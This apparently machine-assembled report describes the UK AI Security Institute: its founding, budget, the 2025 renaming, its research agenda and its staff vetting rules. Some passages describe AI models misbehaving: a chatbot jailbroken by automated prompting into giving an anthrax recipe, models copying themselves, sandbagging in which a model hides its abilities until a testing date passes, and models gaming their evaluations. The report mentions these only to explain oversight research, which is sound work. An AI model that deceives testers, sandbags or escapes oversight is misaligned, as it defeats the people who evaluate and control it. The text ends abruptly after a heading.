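# The UK AI Security Institute: combining security-cleared work with public AI safety research

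## The institute and the problem it was set up to solve

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI systems for dangerous abilities, often before the developers release them, and study how to keep such systems under human control. Part of this work relies on secrets held by Britain's intelligence and defence agencies. AISI does much of the rest openly. It publishes papers, gives away its testing software and funds outside researchers.

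In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, at 10 Downing Street and told him that the pace of AI development surprised even them, as he recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That year his government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce to measure the risks of the newest models. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because AI companies would otherwise be evaluating their own models. Sunak announced a permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute, on 26 October (Donelan, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023), and it was launched on 2 November at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described it as the first institute of its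 kind in the world. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

### Status, money and staff

For most of its life AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke DSIT up and divided its functions among other ministries. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government, though many descriptions still place it in DSIT. Sources differ on exactly where it now sits. Computer Weekly reported a minister telling the Lords that AISI would belong to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which takes in Downing Street and the core of the Cabinet Office, and the Institute for Government, a think tank, assigns responsibility for AI to both. AISI's official government page lists it as part of the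 Cabinet Office, while its own home page still carried the DSIT label that autumn. Either way, AISI is a unit of a ministry, without the separate legal existence of a regulator or a university.

It also has no power over the companies whose products it tests. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document that ministers presented to Parliament, stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. This has not changed since. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill, and that only legislation could change this.

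The institute is well funded by the standards of government bodies that work on AI safety. The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, which is right for 2025/26 but not for later years. In its research budget plans, DSIT (2025) allotted £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in all, to maintain current operations. This is a cut of about 9 per cent before inflation. The department's last annual report, DSIT (2026), repeated the £240 million. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) included an additional £120 million for the institute. If the new money falls within the same four years, it raises the planned budget by half.

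In May 2026, The New York Times reported a larger total of £360 million in government money, without a breakdown. The 2025/26 budget and the four planned years come to £306 million, so the remainder may be earlier spending. The £240 million and the Treasury's £120 million also add up to £360 million, but this seems to be a coincidence, since the newspaper published its figure five months before the Treasury's announcement. The same article reported a budget of about $10 million for the year for AISI's closest American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI's planned £60 million a year is roughly eight times as much at the newspaper's exchange rate.

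Staff numbers are less precise. DSIT said in July 2026 that the institute had "over a 100 technical staff" and had tested more than 30 advanced models. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in total, which is hard to reconcile with the official figure because the institute also employs policy, operations and strategy teams. The two figures do agree on the order of magnitude. The institute also says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of publicly funded computing, without which a team of this size could not run large experiments itself.

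### What it studies

AISI studies frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. When the institute launched, UKAuthority's *UK Government launches AI Safety Institute* described frontier AI as general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Models that counted as frontier in 2023 are now far behind the most capable ones.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In one that The New York Times observed in May 2026, four AISI experts tried various ways of asking a chatbot for help making anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. This evaluation tested safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with such requests. Other evaluations measure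 raw ability. In one of these, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the roughly 20 hours a skilled human hacker would need.

Such tests can show that a model is able to carry out the attack, but a model may fail only because the testers prompted it badly or gave it the wrong tools. DSIT acknowledged in 2023 that evaluations might not find the limits of a system's capabilities or show that its safeguards work. This is one reason the founding plan gave the institute research to do as well as testing.

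In the anthrax case, the danger comes from the user, and the model contributes by doing what the user asks. Alignment addresses a different problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It fails when the system pursues something else, whether or not anyone involved has bad intentions. The AI Security Institute lists alignment among its research areas, along with what it calls control, which covers ways to oversee a system and limit the damage even if it is somewhat misaligned.

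Both are meant to prevent loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. DSIT said this would be more likely if a system could deceive its human operators, copy itself without help, or adapt to attempts to intervene. It also wanted to track whether AI systems could be used to build more powerful ones, because progress might then be very fast. Ministers have since described loss of control more broadly. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question about how the government defines the term, Narayan (2026) referred to models "behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways", which would also cover many ordinary software bugs.

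### Why some of the work is secret and some is open

Four AI experts could establish that the chatbot had written the anthrax recipe. Judging whether it would work, and whether it would give attackers anything they couldn't find in a library, takes people who know how such weapons are made and where attempts usually go wrong. Governments keep much of that knowledge secret. Similarly, someone who knows what hostile states can already do, and how well real networks would hold up, can learn more from an AI's hacking score on a practice network.

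DSIT based its case for a state institute partly on the argument that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions, because these require access to very sensitive knowledge. This is slightly overstated, since AI companies and a few private groups also run such tests, and DSIT acknowledged that most evaluation of advanced systems was taking place inside the companies. But these companies and groups usually have to work without classified information. The tests themselves can also be sensitive, because a set of questions that picks out the hard steps in producing a pathogen gives readers a fair idea of what those steps are.

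Alignment research, by contrast, benefits from openness. Existing methods are imperfect, and most of the work of improving them requires no secret information about weapons. Researchers publish methods, others try to break them, and developers adopt the ones that hold up. These researchers work at companies, universities and non-profits in several countries. Many could not readily obtain a British security clearance, which permits access to classified information, because of their nationality or where they have lived, and some would not accept the restrictions that come with one. AISI itself hires internationally. Xander Davies, who heads the team that attacked the chatbot, is an American who joined after Harvard. Safety methods also need to be shared to be useful, because the companies that would have to use them are mostly private and mostly foreign.

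In the founding document, DSIT promised an institute that could handle very sensitive knowledge, and it also promised to make the institute's work available to the world. These promises are in tension, and there are three simple ways to deal with that.

One option is an all-secret laboratory, perhaps as a branch of an intelligence agency. Everyone in it could see all the relevant information and would work under a single set of rules. But it would have a small pool of recruits, and outside scientists could not check its results. These drawbacks may be acceptable when testing whether a model helps with nerve agents, but they are severe for alignment research, which depends heavily on other people finding the mistakes.

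An all-public institute, by contrast, could hire almost anyone and publish almost everything, and open criticism would make its findings more credible. But it would have to judge weapons risks from public sources, and government agencies could tell it little about what they knew. Ministers would still need a second body to get a full answer.

The third type is a mixed body, such as AISI, which does both security-cleared and open work. The New York Times reported that AISI publishes research, works with Britain's national security agencies, and shares many of its findings only with certain government bodies and companies.

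The best argument for combining classified work and public research in one organisation, rather than splitting them between a secret laboratory and a public institute, is probably that the two subjects overlap. How much it matters that a model deceives its operators depends on what the model could do next, and if that includes breaking into a well-defended network, part of the answer is classified. A cleared researcher who works near the alignment team can steer colleagues towards the problems that matter without telling them why. The public record does not show how often this happens at AISI, so for now the benefit can only be inferred from the institute's design.

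The drawback of combining security-cleared work with public research is that somebody has to decide, result by result, what may be published, and outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was right. In 2023 DSIT complained that neither governments nor anyone else could verify the results of companies' own safety tests. A sceptic could now make the same complaint about whatever AISI withholds. In its risk register for 2025–26, DSIT listed a failure to balance openness and security in research as one of its principal risks and rated it amber-red, though that entry covered British research as a whole, not AISI specifically.

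### The parts of the arrangement

Seven parts make up the arrangement:

- People. AISI recruits from AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies, and the level of vetting depends on the post. Its directors in November 2026 were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).
- Partners. These include GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence.
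- Research. In-house teams work on alignment and control as well as on cyber attacks, chemical and biological misuse, and the influence of AI on people's views.
- Grants. The AI Security Institute reports more than £15 million for outside researchers. Not everyone thinks this a good use of its staff: Cavanaugh and Camilleri give becoming a research funder as an example of what AISI should avoid.
- Publication. AISI releases papers, a Frontier AI Trends Report and Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Other findings stay with agencies and developers.
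- Model access. Developers lend AISI their unreleased models voluntarily. According to The New York Times, they do not tell its researchers how they train them.
- Advice. AISI briefs ministers and officials, and the link has at times been personal. Until September 2026 Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI; the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would give up both full-time posts and stay on as vice-chair.

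## What changed when "Safety" became "Security" in 2025

AISI was called the AI Safety Institute for its first fifteen months. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming it the AI Security Institute. Kyle said its work would not change. Several critics disagreed, and one early news report suggested that the institute had stopped looking at loss of control. Dropping that work would have removed much of the reason for employing alignment researchers there.

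### What ministers announced

Ministers explained the change in the speech and a press release, then ten days later in a letter and a written statement to Parliament. The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team. In the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said that the team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and that one of its subjects would be the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

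Kyle also promised closer work with defence and security bodies. These included Dstl, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which is a British partnership on AI and national security, and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Some of this work had probably already begun. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute "will collaborate" with Dstl. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons committee on science and technology, that AISI's scientists "collaborate closely" with Dstl. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, warned against superficial checks on AI systems meant for defence.

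Kyle also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, both open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. He said in Munich that the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies.

The UK government wrote in its press release that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which reads like a new restriction ending existing work. In his speech, Kyle used the present tense, saying that AISI's staff "are not looking into freedom of speech" and are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. In his written statement of 24 February, titled AI Security Institute, he used softer words, saying that their work "doesn't centre on" these matters. Both of Kyle's versions describe the institute's work as it already was, which implies that ministers had nothing to end.

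In both the written statement and the letter to Onwurah, Kyle said that DSIT was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is about adopting AI safely and responsibly across the economy. He did not say that either would test frontier models for bias, which left AISI's evaluations without a stated replacement.

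Everything else was supposed to stay the same. The press release quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that the focus had been on security from the start. Kyle said in Munich that testing was not a barrier to market access, so the companies had no new obligations.

Officials left loss of control out of the press release, which listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. But Kyle raised it in his speech, saying that AISI's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He added that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic, particularly with artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The letter and the written statement included a warning from the 2025 International AI Safety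 Report that risks might come from the models themselves, as well as from people misusing them.

### Competing explanations of the new name

Kyle said the new name better described the work the institute was already doing. In a video interview reported by ITN, he said he wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". He said that in about seven months as secretary of state he had seen the institute examine what new models could do with chemical, biological and radiological threats, and work with the companies to reduce the dangers before release.

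Decent evidence supports this. AISI had tested for chemical, biological and cyber misuse since its early months. In October 2024, four months before the speech, it listed its evaluation priorities as misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems. Under societal impacts it mentioned whether AI could manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice was safe, but not bias. The list was illustrative, so the omission doesn't prove that bias work had stopped, but it suggests that bias was no longer a high priority.

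The priorities did change, however. In the 2023 founding document, DSIT put both safety and security in scope and listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things the institute would evaluate. When Sunak launched the institute, the UK government said it would provide tools to, for example, check training data for bias.

AISI also did some of this work. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024) describes how its researchers repeated an earlier academic study of image generators with newer models. The pictures had become sharper, but the stereotypes remained. The researchers also built a test in which a language model played a teenager's friend and recommended a career. They wrote profiles with different interests, hobbies and personalities, then varied the teenager's sex and the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class. When a teenager who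 liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time and a historian 4 per cent. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13 and 74 per cent.

This was an evaluation of bias in the ordinary sense, and a fairly good one, since the two careers would lead to different earnings. But in the same publication, AISI said it would build on the bias work by focusing on psychological effects and on how AI affects what people believe. The shift away from bias therefore seems to have begun under Sunak's government, a year before Kyle's speech.

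Critics saw the announcement as a retreat from work on social harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, said he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and argued that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said that if government stopped examining what data companies use to train their models, it would leave those decisions to the largest internet platforms.

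The critics were right that the remit had shrunk. Sunak had promised that the institute would explore "social harms like bias and misinformation" along with the most extreme risks, and ministers had now withdrawn part of that promise in writing. It is less clear how much work stopped. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, noted that AISI had invited grant applications on subjects such as bias in transport and emergency services. He was probably referring to the "systemic" safety grants that it had opened in October 2024. If so, the institute was still willing to fund outside work on bias a few months before the announcement.

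Some people who wanted faster adoption of AI were also unhappy. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Bhatti argued that the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using the technology. In Bhatti's view, ministers were reinforcing the institute's existing focus on narrow AI risk rather than retreating from it.

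The remaining explanation, which fits the timing, is that Britain was adjusting to the new American administration. Axios reported the planned name shortly before Kyle's speech and connected it with US Vice-President JD Vance's appearance earlier that week at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where he said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Members of Congress were also trying to remove "safety" from the name of AISI's American counterpart. Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the summit's main declaration. Meyer read the institute's revised mission as part of a strategy of aligning with President Trump.

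Kyle gave ITN another reason for not signing. He said Britain had accepted most of what was on offer in Paris, but the main declaration did not deal with national security. That explanation is at least consistent with what he announced at the end of that week.

More evidence of American influence came out in March, but it concerned a different decision, the government's delay of a planned bill that would require companies to submit frontier models for testing. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Onwurah's committee asked the science minister whether the delay was a response to Vance and Elon Musk's criticism of Europe's approach. Anonymous sources in the governing Labour Party had told The Guardian that ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration. DSIT replied that it was still refining its proposals and would consult on them.

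The reference to freedom of speech may be the strongest clue to why the name changed. The institute's founding plan covered disinformation campaigns and persuasion by AI but gave it no role in policing what people say, so Kyle was ruling out something AISI had no mandate to do. He may have wanted to reassure people in Washington or Britain who suspected AI safety bodies of censorship. This is an inference from the wording and the date, since none of the official documents mentions American pressure.

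These explanations can all be partly true. A minister who thought "security" described the work better also had good diplomatic reasons to say so that week. The public evidence shows that ministers formally dropped bias as a subject and that AISI had already been moving away from it, but it doesn't establish how much Washington influenced the change.

Meyer also wrote that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI escaping human control, and that it had given up work on societal risks. The article first appeared on the evening of 13 February, American time, before Kyle had spoken. Kyle contradicted the claim about control in his speech, and the institute's plans three months later contradicted both claims.

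### The research agenda of May 2025

On 6 May 2025 the institute published its priorities under the new name. In AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, it listed six areas of risk:

- Cyber misuse, or the use of AI to carry out or support attacks on computer systems.
- Dual-use science, where a model's skill in chemistry or biology could help a weapon-maker as well as a legitimate researcher. AISI named this area but withheld the details.
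- Criminal misuse, the subject of the team that Kyle had announced.
- Autonomous systems, which covers AI taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight.
- Societal resilience, meaning how well the country would cope as AI spreads through its economy and institutions.
- Human influence, or the use of AI to persuade, deceive or manipulate people.

AISI chose among risks by considering whether they could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI made them worse, and whether a government body was best placed to reduce them. A risk of severe and widespread harm did not also have to threaten national security, so it could qualify without any hostile state or criminal behind it.

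Societal resilience is the best example, and AISI described it as a new activity for 2025. Staff planned to use data, interviews and field observation to track how businesses and individuals were using AI. Their concerns included people relying too heavily on AI, markets becoming unstable as many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) interact, and changes in employment damaging the economy. These are social harms by most definitions, but the list did not include bias or discrimination.

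The human influence team studied overt persuasion, one-sided emotional bonds between users and chatbots, and influence too subtle for people to notice. In one experiment, a player acting as a detective tried to work out another player's gender by chatting with them. The second player was told to be either honest or deceptive. Either player could be a person or a chatbot that the researchers had made as humanlike as possible. AISI wanted to measure how well a model could read people's intentions and mislead them. It described such behaviour as a critical step towards loss of control, so its social research overlapped with its work on control.

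On autonomous systems, the team had built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. It also planned tests for sandbagging, in which a model performs badly to hide what it can do. Sandbagging would undermine every other evaluation in the agenda. AISI described a version in which a model behaves well until it sees evidence that the usual date for pre-release testing has passed.

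The criminal misuse team had started by working with other parts of government to write requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing. Staff reworded these to make a larger set, ran them on several models, and had another language model grade each reply as a substantial answer, an insubstantial one or a refusal. AISI acknowledged that the tests used only text and a single question at a time. The tests also measured whether a model would comply, not whether its answer would help a criminal.

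Alignment and control each had a section among the planned solutions. The control team wanted methods that would still work on systems much more capable than those of 2025. The alignment team began with honesty because it reasoned that a deceptive system could hide its other flaws. It wanted methods that would keep working as AI passed human-level generality and approached superintelligence, a goal well outside the everyday meaning of national security.

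Ministers also continued to discuss the possibility of losing control over advanced AI after the name change. In December 2025, Narayan told Parliament that many experts took this possibility seriously and that AISI's role was to build up evidence on such risks for the government.

### What AISI posted before and after

An agenda is a list of intentions, so it is worth checking against what the institute went on to publish. AISI keeps an index of its blog posts, with a title and usually a short summary for each. It lists 23 posts for the year up to 13 February 2025, the day before the Munich speech, and 33 for the year that began with the speech. Sorted by title and summary into the subject that seems most central, they divide as follows:

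| Main subject | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, alignment and control | 2 (9%) | 7 (21%) |
| Misuse, safeguards and model security | 2 (9%) | 7 (21%) |
| Effects on people and society | 2 (9%) | 5 (15%) |
| Testing methods, tools and general results | 10 (43%) | 9 (27%) |
| Institute news, plans and partnerships | 7 (30%) | 5 (15%) |
| Total | 23 | 33 |

Posts on loss of control and related subjects went from two to seven. The later ones include the self-copying tests, a software library for experiments on controlling AI agents, and a comparison of ten ways to detect sandbagging. Posts on misuse and security also went from two to seven, and two of the seven were about crime, which had no post of its own the year before. Posts on people and society increased too, with studies of chatbots as a source of information for voters, of AI persuasion, and of productivity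 at work.

None of the 56 titles or summaries from either year mentions bias or discrimination. AISI's career-advice study came out on 9 February 2024, five days before the count starts. A longer first period would have included it, but we would have had to read the post to find the mention of bias, because the summary in the index leaves it out.

These numbers are small, and some posts could be sorted differently. A February 2025 post on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, is under methods here, and a March 2025 post on reducing both misuse and loss of control is under plans. Both could go under loss of control instead, which would change that category's figures from two and seven to three and eight. Twelve posts have no date in the index, but the dates of the posts around them make the year clear in every case. AISI's own subject labels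 do not help much, since many posts are labelled only "Organisation".

The comparison also has weaknesses that better sorting would not fix. The institute was growing, so it would probably have posted more under any name, and research takes long enough that staff must have begun the work behind some of the spring 2025 posts before the speech. A short announcement counts as much as a year-long study. Most importantly, the index leaves out whatever AISI did not publish. Ministers put chemical and biological weapons first when they explained the new name, yet no post in the following year had them as its main subject, which does not show that AISI had stopped working on them. The count can show that the institute kept publishing alignment and social research.

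Cyber attacks were prominent in Kyle's speech, but no AISI post in the year after it was mainly about them. Between mid-February and late October 2026, AISI published at least eight posts on what AI can do in cyber attack or defence. The models' growing skill at hacking probably explains this increase better than the name change, which was by then more than a year old.

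## Who needs security clearance and who does not

AISI vets some of its staff far more thoroughly than others because only part of its work relies on government secrets. It tells applicants on its *Careers* page that requirements vary by role and that some roles need no national security vetting.

### What each level checks

Everyone who works for the British government must first meet the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), a hiring check that does not count as a security clearance. The employer confirms the person's identity, right to work in Britain and employment history, and checks for unspent convictions, which the law still requires people to disclose. According to *National security vetting*, the government's 2024 guide to clearance levels, the BPSS gives access to information marked OFFICIAL, the lowest British classification. In exceptional cases, someone with only the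 BPSS can see SECRET material under supervision, with written authorisation.

The three main clearances add further checks:

| Level | Additional checks | What it allows | Review due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Terrorism Check (CTC) | Security questionnaire, employer's records, all convictions including spent ones, and the records of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency | Work near public figures at risk of terrorist attack, at certain sensitive sites, or with information useful to terrorists | 10 years |
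| Security Check (SC) | Credit and financial history | Regular unsupervised access to SECRET material, and occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | 10 years |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Full review of finances, a long interview, and enquiries with referees | Regular unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material, and any access to the part of it that officials restrict further with codewords | 7 years |

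Some contractors face earlier reviews, and a few posts need enhanced versions of SC or DV. The CTC does not give routine access to SECRET material, so an AISI researcher who has passed only a CTC cannot read intelligence reports, which normally require at least SC.

### From job offer to clearance

*United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the official guidance for applicants, explains that people cannot apply for clearance without a sponsor, usually a human resources officer or a company's security controller. The sponsor confirms that the post requires clearance and that the BPSS checks are complete, then opens the application. The candidate fills in a questionnaire, and United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), a unit of the Cabinet Office, checks the answers against official records.

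DV candidates also have a video interview, which usually lasts about three hours. The *DV* guidance pack lists family, finances, travel, drug and alcohol use, sexual history and beliefs among the possible subjects. The interviewer looks for anything that could expose the candidate to bribery, blackmail or pressure. CTC and SC candidates have an interview only if the other checks leave a concern.

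UKSV or the department concerned then decides. It can grant the clearance outright, attach restrictions, schedule an early review of a particular risk, or refuse. Staff and contractors can appeal within the organisation and then to an independent panel, but an outside applicant without a job offer cannot. The sponsoring organisation owns the clearance and must tell UKSV when the holder leaves or no longer needs it.

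UKSV gives applicants no fixed timetable. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) recorded targets of 25 days for CTC and SC and 95 days for DV. UKSV completed only 7 per cent of DV cases on time in April 2022, and only 15 per cent of CTC and SC cases that September. By November, this had risen to 54 per cent for DV and 36 per cent for CTC and SC.

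By the government's account, the service has since recovered. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that UKSV was meeting all its targets (Parallel Parliament, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, 2025). When another MP asked for the longest wait in the previous two years, Jarvis declined to give it on national security grounds, but said that the time depended on the clearance level and the complexity of the person's background (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026). If the targets have not changed since 2023, an SC should usually take about a month and a DV three months or more. AI researchers who have worked in several countries may well wait longer.

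Residence can matter much more than processing time. Most of the checks rely on British records, which contain little about a person who has just arrived. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) put the required period of residence at 3 to 10 years, depending on the level of clearance, but added that a shorter stay was not necessarily a bar.

The government says in *Vetting explained*, updated in October 2025, that relatively few posts are now reserved for British nationals, though vetting officers may ask about an applicant's nationality and foreign connections, especially with countries that have difficult relations with Britain. Because where an applicant has lived also matters, a British citizen who has spent the past decade at a company in California could find DV harder to get than a foreigner who has spent it in London.

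### How AISI applies the rules

AISI requires only the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) for many research posts. It set this requirement in its June 2026 *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement for the Model Transparency team and in its September 2026 *Misuse Red Team* advertisement. In both, AISI expressed a "strong preference" for people eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) and invited applicants of any nationality. AISI says it will state in the advertisement when a role needs more than the BPSS.

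Model Transparency studies whether models can recognise and game their tests. Its staff can see reasoning records from several companies' models, and they may review a developer's safety case before the developer decides whether to release a model. The Misuse Red Team tries to break the safeguards on frontier models' dangerous capabilities. Both teams handle information that could do damage if it leaked, but much of it belongs to the companies, whereas clearances exist to protect government secrets. AISI presumably protects company information mainly through agreements with developers and its own computer security.

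The people who build that security do need clearance. The AI Security Institute's July 2026 *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* advertisement made appointment conditional on SC. Applicants did not need to hold it already, because AISI would sponsor them. Its June 2026 *Director AISI* advertisement set the same condition for a post that leads the institute's dealings with the national security community.

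AISI has given inconsistent UK residence requirements for these clearances. Its careers page says that CTC and SC usually require two or more years of UK residence, and DV ten or more. The security engineer's advertisement said that SC applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. Another AISI advertisement, which a jobs site reposted, gave two years for SC and around five for DV.

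AISI has not explained the differences. It may want a longer record from security engineers, whose mistakes could expose everyone else's data, or it may have copied the wording from another employer. Other public bodies set their own figures. The Welsh parliament, for example, asks all applicants whether they have lived in Britain for at least three years (Senedd, *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?*, 2020). AISI qualifies all its figures with "usually", "normally" or "typically", so they are best read as rough guides to what vetting officers will accept.

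AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, but non-technical staff must meet the civil service nationality rules. These admit British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work, and many EU citizens with settled status, among others. Most Americans would not qualify, although the United States has the largest pool of people with experience at frontier AI companies.

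### Three invented recruits

Suppose three Brazilian machine-learning researchers apply to AISI. Ana has just arrived in Britain, Bruno has lived there for three years and Clara for twelve. They are equally skilled, and nothing in their pasts would worry a vetting officer.

| Post | Ana (just arrived) | Bruno (3 years) | Clara (12 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher in Model Transparency or the Misuse Red Team (BPSS) | Yes, but lacks the preferred CTC eligibility | Yes | Yes |
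| Security engineer (SC) | No | Yes by the careers page, no by the advertisement | Yes |
| Technical post requiring DV | No | No | Yes |
| Non-technical post, such as strategy | No | No | Unclear |

Ana can take a research post if AISI sponsors her visa. She may have to supply a police certificate from Brazil, because the BPSS covers criminal records and British records would show nothing about her. After two years she should become eligible for CTC or SC clearance, if the careers page is right.

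Bruno's chances of becoming a security engineer depend on which figure AISI applies. The advertisement is the safer guide because it is specific to the job. He does not meet even the lower figure for DV, which is five years.

Clara has lived in Britain long enough for any level of clearance, though she would still have to pass the checks. She may not meet the nationality rules for the non-technical post. The careers page suggests that she does if she has indefinite leave to remain, the British form of permanent residence. The director's advertisement was stricter, accepting that status only from people who were eligible by the end of 2020 for the scheme that protects EU citizens and their families after Brexit. If all three were Canadian, they would meet the nationality rules for non-technical posts as Commonwealth citizens, provided they had the right to work, but vetting would still require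 the same length of residence.

### Where staff come from and what they earn

AISI's leaders have come from both the secret and the open sides of its work. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director after Oliver Ilott, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. His official biography, *Interim Director*, also lists running an AI research laboratory and leading the response to major terrorist incidents. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described the appointment as a sign that AISI's focus on national security was now firmly established.

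In June 2026, the AI Security Institute's *About* page said that its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and a research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It listed former Downing Street and national security officials among the policy, operations and strategy staff.

AISI put its total staff at about 200 when it advertised for a director. The New York Times's lower figure of roughly 100 matches the number of technical staff, so it probably covers only them.

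Technical staff receive a base salary roughly in line with civil service pay, plus a "technical talent allowance", which is ordinary pay despite its name. In the September 2026 advertisement, total pay ranged from £65,000 to £145,000, and the allowance made up £70,395 of the top figure. AISI pays a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent on the base salary only, which comes to about £21,600 a year at the top level. On the whole salary, it would be about £42,000.

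The allowance is for technical skill, and clearance doesn't seem to increase it. The security engineer needed SC clearance and the red-team researcher didn't, but both jobs had the same pay bands. Non-technical staff earn less. The AI Security Institute offered a strategy lead £54,415, which is below the lowest technical band.

The pay gap is widest at the top. In June 2026, AISI sought two equal co-leaders: a director for policy, national security and operations, and a chief research officer for the science. The director's post paid £100,000 to £162,500, while the *Chief Research Officer* advertisement offered £230,000 to £240,000. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI pays less than the private sector but credit it with bringing top technical talent into government.

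Hiring rules, as well as money, made recruitment difficult. British law requires the civil service to hire on merit through fair and open competition, which takes time. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI approached the Commission in 2024 and explained that the people it wanted were used to starting work within a week of applying. The Commission, which can exempt appointments from open competition, tried out "class approvals" with AISI. These let the institute hire a small number of people for certain types of role without a full competition each time, as long as candidates passed technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, expanded the pilot and then offered the approach to other organisations. It publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

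These exemptions speed up selection but do not remove any vetting. They may also be temporary. Stuart (2024), writing to departments as head of the Commission, referred to initial exceptions of up to two years. If AISI hired Ana this way, her first appointment could end around the time she became eligible for SC, unless the institute found a way to keep her.

Several senior people have left or changed roles. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the institute's founders, left the civil service in August 2024 (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). Yarin Gal is no longer a research director. By June 2026, Ilott had become a director general in DSIT and was recruiting for both leadership posts. De Zoete and Burnikell were directors by November, two months after Leung changed roles.

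Irving's departure probably matters most for alignment. He joined from Google DeepMind in April 2024 as research director and later became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026, he said he was returning to the San Francisco area for family reasons and would start a non-profit for alignment research. He planned to stay on as an adviser and called AISI his favourite job so far. He also thought that friction with the rest of government had in many ways fallen, because the institute had earned more freedom through good results.

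This does not show that staff are leaving in large numbers, since AISI publishes no turnover rate and people at the top of a young organisation often move on after two or three years. But experienced research leaders are hard to replace, and AISI was still inviting interest in a research director's post in October 2026. AISI seems to expect some turnover, as it asked the new director to stay for at least three years and the chief research officer for only one, and neither period was binding.

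### What a divided workforce costs

AISI has not published how many of its staff hold each clearance, or how often a lack of clearance holds up their work. The drawbacks described below are therefore inferences from the rules and the advertisements.

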